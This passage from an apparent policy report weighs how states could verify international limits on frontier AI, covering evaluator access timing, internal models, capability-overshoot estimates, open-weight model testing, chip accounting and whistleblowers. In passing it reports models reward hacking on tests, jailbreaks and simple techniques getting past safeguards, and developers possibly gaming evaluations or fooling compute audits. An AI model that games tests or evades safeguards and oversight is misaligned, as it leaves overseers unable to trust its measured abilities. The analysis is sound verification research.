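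| After release | Through a customer account, reveals almost nothing new. Without safeguards, reveals hidden abilities and raw reasoning, which stay valuable until a rival's own models are as good. | Reveals the design, the classifiers and, at worst, the weights, but little about the launch. The value lasts as long as it would have done with early deep access, less the months before release. |

Which cost is greater depends on how long each secret would otherwise have lasted. Suppose that early news of a model's abilities is worth a to the rival for each month it has it, and that knowing the design is worth b a month. Black-box access T months before release then costs the developer's country aT. Deep access at release costs bD, where D is the number of further months for which the design would have stayed secret. Depth costs more than timing when:

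bD > aT

For illustration, let a = 1, b = 0.5, T = 3 months and D = 12 months. Early black-box access costs 3 and late deep access costs 6. Deep access before release costs 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5, more than the other two combined, because the rival also gets the design three months sooner. If the design would have leaked after four months anyway, late deep access costs only 2, and timing matters more than depth.

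Timing therefore matters more than depth for short-lived news about the leader's newest model, such as the cryptography weaknesses of late 2026 or a hacking tool that a government is already using. Depth matters more for a closed model if rivals have not worked out its training recipe, or if its weights would let them skip months of development. Depth matters little for a model that the rival has already matched, because b is then close to zero.

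The burdens of deep access and early access therefore fall unevenly on the United States and China. Some Chinese companies publish their weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. Anyone can then study the model's internals, although the training data and methods may stay secret. Those companies give up almost nothing by allowing deep tests after release, so their main remaining concern is early access. The leading American companies don't publish their weights, so they would give up far more under a deal that allowed deep tests of released models, even if both countries signed identical terms.

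Even those who think depth of access matters more than timing count early access as a security risk. Charnock and colleagues describe "no external access before deployment" as the option with the least security risk, lower than even black-box testing before release. That ranking doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because in their scheme evaluators who wait for release also get only the commercial version, with its safeguards on. They seem to think early black-box tests add little risk, though they had private evaluators in mind. They don't recommend waiting for release, because evaluators would then find a dangerous ability only after the public had the model.

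## The case that released models cannot show whether a limit is kept

Testing only released models protects the secrets of the state under inspection, but it may not give the inspecting state the information it needs. In the earlier example, the agreement limits models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. If evaluators buy access to a released model and it breaks in, its developer has violated the agreement. If every released model fails to break in, the companies may be keeping to the limit, or one of them may have a stronger model that it hasn't put on sale. The test results would be the same either way, so tests of released models can prove a breach of such a limit but not compliance.

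### What a test score proves

The limit applies to the strongest model a company has, while customers can test only what the company has chosen to sell. For any company:

measured score ≤ what the released version can do ≤ what the same model can do without safeguards ≤ what the company's best model can do

If the measured score is above the limit, so are the three quantities to its right, but a score below the limit does not show how high those three may be.

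Even the released version may be able to do more than its score suggests, because evaluators have limited test budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it caps its standard hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. In larger exercises it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks scores would probably keep rising with more. Evaluators can also miss an ability if they make too few attempts, since a model that succeeds one time in twenty will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time.

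A high score is stronger evidence, but evaluators have to rule out cheating. Models sometimes score points without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff search each batch of test runs for such cases, with software and by hand, before they publish a result. An accused state would certainly raise the possibility of reward hacking. But if the model is on sale, a third country can buy access and repeat the test, which makes a breach unusually easy to prove to others.

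The think-tank paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two necessary jobs. Inspectors check that the AI work a state has declared follows the rules, and that the state has no large-scale AI work it hasn't declared. Testing released models does part of the first job, because a company declares a model by selling it, but it does not check for undeclared work.

### Models that stay inside the company

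A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its best model in-house. A model that speeds up research can be worth more there than on sale, and the company can run it with fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

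Even a domestic regulator has trouble seeing models that a company deploys only internally. Once a model is released, the regulator can learn about it from user complaints, research, press coverage and competitors' analysis, whether or not the company cooperates. Without those sources, it depends on what the company decides to disclose. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, deal with this problem.

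The European Union's AI Act probably covers internal models. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and its main research exemption covers only systems built solely for scientific research. But nobody has tested those boundaries, and the regulator learns much less about internal models than about released ones. When a company places a model on the market, it must give the regulator a detailed report on the model's abilities and test results. For a model used only internally, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

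California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, cover developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review those assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, a term neither law defines. The state does not receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. New York also requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they have.

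The fourth set was a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, far more than the state laws require. But its ban on models that break the rules applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody, and the department can't demand documents from a company it doesn't know to ask. Kwon and Casper concluded that a company could run a highly capable internal model for years, in breach of the bill's requirements, without officials finding out unless an employee told them or the company released it.

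To show that a rule applies, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator can often demand those facts only after it has shown that the rule applies.

Internal models also change too often for occasional checks. A company that sells a model needs stable versions because its customers build on them, but it can retrain an internal model daily, connect it to new tools and split it into variants for different jobs. A model that passed an assessment in January may be considerably stronger by March, even if no single change looked important enough to report. An agreement between states would have to define when a changed model counts as a new one. The European and American rules mostly leave that decision to the company.

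Kwon and Casper think the problem could be solved. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing starts. But a foreign government can't use its rival's domestic powers, so it would have to trust the rival's regulator, which would be relying largely on the companies' summaries. Kwon and Casper's study covers American and European rules, so it doesn't show what Chinese regulators can see of Chinese companies' internal models.

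Inviting a private evaluator helps only partly. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. A Chinese official reading the assessment would still have to take METR's word for much of it, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

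How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones varies between companies and over time. If a company's released model scores just below the limit, even a small gap could put an unreleased model over it, so the released model's score can't show that the company is keeping the limit.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can also release a model while keeping its most dangerous abilities from customers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 1 September 2026 it launched their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

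Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine which are blocked. As with Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests on most of Anthropic's services. The safeguards triggered consistently on every hacking test Anthropic ran. Fable 5.1 therefore scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not report separate hacking scores for it.

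The same weights did far better with the safeguards off. In one test, Anthropic gave its models a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%), compared with 131 (52%) for Claude Opus 5. In another test, based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 attempts.

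If an agreement forbade any model to succeed in more than three-quarters of the Firefox trials, Mythos 5.1 would be well over the limit. But a foreign evaluator with a Fable 5.1 account would mostly be scoring Opus 4.8, and might report that Anthropic was in compliance even though the weights it was paying to use exceeded the limit.

The evaluator would still see part of the model's ability. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, because that helps defenders fix their own software, but not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. Anthropic's recent models differ least in finding flaws. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. The models differed much more in turning flaws into attacks. The safeguards block that ability, and an evaluator checking a limit on hacking would most need to measure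 it.

An evaluator could try to jailbreak Fable 5.1, which Anthropic judges to be extremely difficult but not impossible. The attempt would prove a breach if it succeeded, but otherwise it would show only that the safeguards had held.

In this case Anthropic published Mythos 5.1's scores, so nobody needed a secret test to learn them. Its reasons for publishing included its own safety policy and customers who want a strong security tool. A company that had agreed to a limit and then exceeded it would have a strong reason to leave those results out.

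The version that evaluators test can also differ from the developer's best in less obvious ways. AISI first tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Under an agreement that banned models able to complete Cooling Tower, the earlier checkpoint would have passed and the later one would have failed, although both had the same name. A company that hosts its own model could also send weaker answers to accounts it suspected of belonging to foreign officials. Evaluators could use disguised accounts, as the distillers did, but they would have trouble proving afterwards what the company had served them. Neither difficulty arises with downloadable weights, which are the same for everyone.

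### How far past the limit a company can get

Suppose now that a company releases every model it makes, without safeguards, and evaluators test each one perfectly. They would still be late. If capability doubles every d months, a company that keeps improving its models after crossing the limit will, after L months, have a model that exceeds it by a factor of:

overshoot = 2^(L/d)

L is the detection lag. If the lag is six months and capability doubles every four months, the overshoot is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the company never releases the model and nothing else reveals it, neither L nor the overshoot has an upper bound.

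The formula needs a capability that researchers can measure as a single number. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. For example, AISI estimated that in its test setup Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. In November 2025 AISI estimated it at eight months for hacking tasks. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. AISI then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed far above its own trend.

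Progress may since have sped up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter article on METR's study of Anthropic, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Halving the 4.2-month figure gives 2.1 months. This is a rough upper estimate of the pace, because METR measured the speed-up on an index of benchmark scores rather than in task length, and the 4.2-month figure already reflects some of the faster period.

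| Doubling time | Overshoot after 1 month | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's earlier hacking estimate) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4.7 months (AISI's later hacking estimate) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.2 months (software tasks) | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2.1 months (if progress has doubled in speed) | 1.4 | 3.7 | 7.2 |

The four-month column matches the earlier example of a model that crosses the limit on 1 March and comes out on 1 June, and the one-month column matches early testing of the same model. On the 4.2-month estimate, early access would have reduced the overshoot from 1.9 to 1.2.

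In that example the evaluators would also underestimate the breach. At the end of June they would be testing a model that exceeded the limit in March, perhaps only slightly, and the accused company could plausibly blame the result on noise in the test. By then the company's newest internal model would be nearly twice as far along.

Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon. It doesn't cover every release, and in the spring of 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A government would presumably assign more staff. But if capability doubled every 4.2 months, states that wanted to keep the overshoot below a factor of 1.5 would have to detect a breach within about two and a half months. A 20-business-day test would use more than a third of that time.

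One answer to delay is to set the limit low. States can take the level at which they think the real danger begins and divide it by the expected overshoot. With a six-month lag and an overshoot by a factor of 2.7, the ceiling would be a little over a third of the dangerous level. Companies would lose much harmless and valuable capability, and the margin would not protect against a company that held its model back for longer than six months.

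### How much weight the overshoot can bear

The measure behind the factor of 2.7 has known faults. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Any limit worth negotiating now would be in hours, where the formula is more reliable.

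In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in METR's timings of human experts would affect its results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the six-month overshoot between about 2.5 and 3.0. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The overshoot is therefore better established than the horizons, and two governments that wrote "eight hours" into an agreement could sincerely disagree about whether a model had reached it. They would do better to name the exact tests and the pass mark.

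The measure is also unreliable above 16 hours, according to METR. A company that overshot an eight-hour limit by a factor of 2.7 would have a model with a horizon of nearly 22 hours, too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) confirm that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

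The most sceptical view is that benchmark trends are a poor guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. If real ability doubles more slowly than test scores do, the overshoot in real ability is also smaller. This matters more for judging how dangerous a breach is than for deciding whether a company has broken a limit, because the agreement would define the limit by tests. The smaller overshoot is less reassuring for hacking, because Mythos Preview has already taken over whole simulated company networks, although AISI's practice networks had no active defenders.

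### Which limits late tests can check

The limit discussed so far covers every model a company has. States could agree to a narrower one, and the value of testing after release depends a great deal on which limit they choose.

| What the limit forbids | A released model scores above it | Every released model scores below it | Can tests of released models verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model above the ceiling | Proves a breach, perhaps months after training | Shows nothing about unreleased models | Breaches only, and late |
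| Internal deployment of such a model | Proves that the company has one and makes earlier internal use very likely | Shows nothing about models in internal use | Breaches only, and indirectly |
| Release of such a model | Proves a breach soon after launch | Is good evidence of compliance if the tests are thorough | Largely yes |
| Use of any model for a banned purpose, such as attacking power grids | Shows that someone could use the model that way | Leaves open misuse of unreleased or weaker models | No |

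A limit on use is the hardest to check by testing, because a test measures what a model can do, not what people do with it. Testing one copy is not enough, because enforcing rules on how a deployed model runs requires knowing about and monitoring every copy, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains.

A limit on release is much easier to check, as long as the agreement specifies what the limit covers. If it covers the product as sold, evaluators need only an ordinary account, and Fable 5.1's safeguards would count in its favour. If it covers the underlying model, evaluators need the version without safeguards, which raises the same problem as Mythos 5.1. The distinction hardly matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The agreement would also have to address limited release, because a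 company could give a model to hundreds of selected organisations and foreign evaluators would have no way to buy it.

### Whether a limit on release alone is worth having

Some of the worst dangers come from wide availability. A criminal gang or terrorist group can't train a leading model, but it can open an account or download weights. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear a public model that helps such people make a biological weapon, whichever country it comes from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, as one example, that states might want to check that powerful models are widely deployed only after tests have found their risks manageable.

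A release limit also solves much of the problem of delay. A breach begins on the day of release, so the months of internal use before it no longer count towards the lag. If testing takes a month, the overshoot at a 4.2-month doubling time is a factor of about 1.2. Neither state has to show the other an unreleased model or trust the other's regulators. The company can withdraw a closed model once evaluators find a breach, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

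A release limit would do little about the models that rivals most fear each other having. A government could still use an unreleased model to break into foreign networks, and its companies could still use one to build the next. Kwon and Casper point out that the models a company uses internally for research today help determine what it can release later. A company that kept to a release limit could therefore have models well above it on the day the agreement ended.

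The limit might make this worse by encouraging companies to keep their strongest models in-house or to offer them only to their own government. But companies fund training partly from customer revenue, so a model they can't sell is harder to finance. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how much a government is willing to pay, and in an arms race it might pay a lot.

Two governments that mainly fear criminals and terrorists could therefore make a release limit work with little more than customer accounts and a shared set of tests. If they mainly fear each other, they would need a way to learn about unreleased models.

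## The case that released models and other evidence together are enough

Testing is only one way to learn about a rival's unreleased models. Two governments could test each model after its release, track the chips that a forbidden model would need, and question the people who would have to build it. Supporters of late access accept that this evidence would reveal some breaches months after they happened, but argue that a state can tolerate the delay if it still has time to respond.

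### Why strong models come out

A company that has spent heavily on a model usually wants to sell it. Z.ai earned revenue of $105 million in 2025 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July investors valued it at $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Such investors expect new products, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. American companies feel the same pressure, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5 about two months after it withheld Mythos Preview.

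Chinese policy also favours release. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. China gains that influence by releasing models that foreigners can download.

Companies are under less pressure to release their models when the state funds them. The same report describes leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A government that already covers a company's losses could also pay it to keep a model secret. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would make it much harder for foreigners to test them without permission.

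### Testing a rival's models without its consent

An evaluator can test a released model as often as the budget allows and retest it when someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities. CAISI can download China's open-weight models without permission, and has evaluated them since 2025, following instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan.

In its first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. In safeguard tests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". The Chinese government is unlikely to accept the findings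 as neutral, but anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

Later reports came out faster, and some covered less:

| Chinese model | Release | CAISI's report | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | During 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Ability on many subjects, cost, safeguards, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Ability on eight benchmarks, censorship |
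| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Ability on nine benchmarks, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Ability on nine benchmarks, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Hacking only, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute |

The time from release to report fell from 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking to 22 for GLM-5.2 and seven for Kimi K3. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

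The 2026 reports also made it harder for a developer to game the results. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any scores and included two whose questions are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro had matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's tests it matched one about eight months old. Developers competing for customers want high scores, but under a capability limit they would want low ones and could train a model to fail questions they had seen. Evaluators would then need private questions even more.

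CAISI also began to put all models on one scale, with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to every model's results gives each model an ability score. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. Two states could write a limit as a score on such a scale and replace worn-out tests without renegotiating the limit, as long as some models had taken both the old and new tests. They would still have to agree on how much weight to give each subject.

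CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. Z.ai had published no hacking results, but CAISI found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. CAISI did not remove the model's trained refusals, so the weights may be capable of more. However, GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten tasks that involved building attacks.

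UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how quickly testing after launch could catch a breach of an agreement. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If an agreement had banned the release of any model that could do so, evaluators would have had proof of a breach within a week of the launch, four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights.

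A breach that narrow would be easy to dispute. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the evaluators ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 came from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, perhaps because the set-ups differed. A written limit would need a margin for such variation.

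Two months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The research came from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Testing after release had shown the danger clearly, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

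China can't test the leading American models this way, because their weights are closed. An agreement that relied on late access would therefore have to give each side the right to test the other's closed models after release, with the safeguards off.

### How late is too late

Arms-control negotiators have long had to decide how late they could safely discover a breach. In a 1985 study, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded from almost 40 years of experience that the only workable standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. In 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, President Reagan's arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, said verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant breach early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit.

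For a limit on AI, the standard comes down to three lengths of time. L is the detection lag, R is the time a state needs to respond, and S is the time it takes for the breach to give the cheating state an advantage that matters. Verification is effective when:

L + R ≤ S

In the earlier example of a model that crosses the limit on 1 March, the lag is four months. If the other state then needs two months to fix the flaws in its networks and restart its own companies' work, late testing is good enough only if the breach does no serious harm for six months. By then, at recent rates of progress, the cheating company's best model might exceed the limit by a factor of 2.7. Late tests alone always fail the standard for a model that the company never releases.

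A state can also improve its position by shortening R. It could keep chips and training plans ready so that its companies could resume quickly, and it could help hospitals and banks install security fixes faster. But a rival might take the chips and plans as a sign that the state was preparing to cheat.

The hardest quantity to agree on is S. SIPRI noted that people who argue about verification are often really disagreeing about military doctrine. In the 1960s and 1970s, American officials wanted "adequate" verification because they thought small changes in the balance between already huge nuclear arsenals made no difference. Those who later wanted "effective" verification thought even a marginal lead was valuable. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and gave missile-tracking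 radars as an example. One such radar, at Krasnoyarsk, plainly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but could have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

Governments would have the same disagreement about AI. A state can tolerate learning of a breach late if an extra few months of progress is like a few more warheads on top of thousands, but not if those months let a rival break the cryptography that protects military communications or use AI to build better AI. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the capability, so states might accept late detection for a limit on general ability but refuse it for a limit on hacking.

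A late discovery can also leave it unclear whether a state broke a treaty. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-23 missile from 1988. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, recounts that the United States learned only in 1990 that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23s, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. None of the three had signed the treaty, so it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken it. The same problem could arise under an AI agreement if a Chinese or American company kept a forbidden model in a country that had not signed it.

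According to a warning in the same issue of The Foreign Service Journal, weak verification can leave a government wrongly believing that a threat has gone, which makes it unlikely to develop other ways to reduce the threat. It also gives a rival that expects to escape detection a reason to cheat. American law requires a formal assessment of verification when the president sends a treaty to the Senate. An agreement that relied on customer accounts alone would struggle to pass, because its supporters would have to show how the United States could find a model that was never released.

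### Counting and checking chips

Even a secret frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips to train. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose starting with those chips. Only a few companies make them, so governments can track them from the factory, whereas a search for hidden data centres could miss a large training run that a state has spread over many small sites.

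Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, and states could begin immediately. Alternatively, a chip could report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message, and it would sign the reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. The method reveals only a rough location, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

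Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a log of every job, inspectors check the log, and the owner then shows that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run:

unverified chip-hours = (chips × hours) − verified chip-hours

For illustration, 20,000 chips running for 90 days provide 43.2 million chip-hours. To rule out a forbidden run that needs 10 million, inspectors have to confirm what the chips did for at least 33.2 million of them, or 77%.

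Inspectors can check a log entry by re-running part of the job. They take the job's code and data, repeat a short stretch in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the result with the log. In this illustration, a company would have to falsify about 23% of its log to hide the forbidden run. If inspectors re-ran ten stretches chosen at random, they would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one false entry (1 − 0.77^10).

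That figure assumes that a false entry always fails the re-run, but a company could, for example, log a real job and claim that it took twice as long as it did, freeing half the logged time for something else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate how efficiently each job could run and compare the data centre's power use with the log. They list that estimate among the unsolved problems, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run. There is also no data centre yet that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

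Other methods reveal less about the work itself. Scher and Thiergart consider a limit on connections especially promising. Groups of, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little more than text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but not the company's code. The limit would suit data centres that only serve customers, but it could not be used where a company legitimately trains models, which requires fast connections.

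A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare what is in the chip's memory with the declared job without showing either to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

### Asking the people who would know

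Hundreds of people may help build and run a frontier model, and any of them could reveal a secret one. A whistleblower programme would let them report a breach privately, protect them from punishment and perhaps pay them. If 200 people know about a secret model and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls to 18%. A government could probably lower it further by picking loyal staff and threatening the rest, and it could divide the work so that few people knew its purpose.

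Interviews let inspectors question the same people, compare their accounts and follow up on contradictions. They work less well if the staff have rehearsed. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, break into networks or recruit an insider without the other state's agreement. But a government that finds a breach this way may be unable to prove it to other countries without exposing its sources.

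Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to combine these methods with the technical ones into six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, could check compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Outlook in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip records traces of its work for confidential analysis | One side may distrust the chip's supplier | Unsolved technical problems; states might have to replace insecure chips |
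| Taps on the network | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The devices could themselves leak secrets | Possible on existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors and re-running | Power meters and partial re-runs check the log | A company may be able to fool the re-run | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted data centres |
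| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches privately | Loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully | Simple, with precedents |
| Intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Findings are hard to prove to others | Precedented, and possible without the rival's consent |

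Baker and colleagues expected that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about an early agreement, judging that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon, because more intrusive access, such as physical inspection, can often replace missing technology. But they too wrote that most of the methods would take years of research. For now, a state would have to rely largely on chip counts, interviews, whistleblowers and its own spies.

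Only some of that research can wait for a political agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, AI verification would become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. States would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and they would need to start with an incomplete system and the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when leaders want to. A crisis could motivate leaders to act, as the Cuban missile crisis did in the United States and the Soviet Union, but it would leave little time to invent the equipment.

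### What chip counts miss

Counting chips shows how much computing power a company used, which is only a rough guide to what its model can do. For example, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training. Under an agreement that limited only the main training run, called pre-training, there would have been no new run to record. Yet within about three months of GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai had a model that Anthropic compared to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

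States could also count later training, but they would still have to keep lowering the ceiling. If better methods each year halved the computing power needed for a given ability, a ceiling of 10 million chip-hours would have to fall to 5 million after one year and 2.5 million after two. A lower ceiling would catch more harmless work and require inspectors to visit more data centres. Scher and Thiergart already thought that inspectors might need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because several such sites could train a model together.

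Secret use of a finished model is even harder to find. A company needs far fewer chips to run a model for a small research team than to train it. Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. That would cover most frontier training but could miss a hacking unit using one forbidden model. If that model existed before the agreement began, records of new training would not reveal it.

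The methods would work best together. An agreement could set a computing limit low enough that few models under it would reach the banned ability, and use tests of released models to check whether that was still true. If a released model reached the banned ability with less computing power than the limit allowed, both governments would know to lower the limit. Until then, unreleased models trained with the same methods could have the banned ability, but commercial pressure usually leads to the release of a comparable model within months.

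### Inspectors in the data centre or evaluators at the model

Supporters of late access rightly emphasise that early testing is also limited to the models a state hands over. A government that wanted to cheat could submit every model but one, and pre-release access would not help evaluators find the missing model. Chip accounting might show that the state had done more computing than the submitted models could explain. States can also agree to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt, a presumption that Baker and colleagues take from nuclear non-proliferation.

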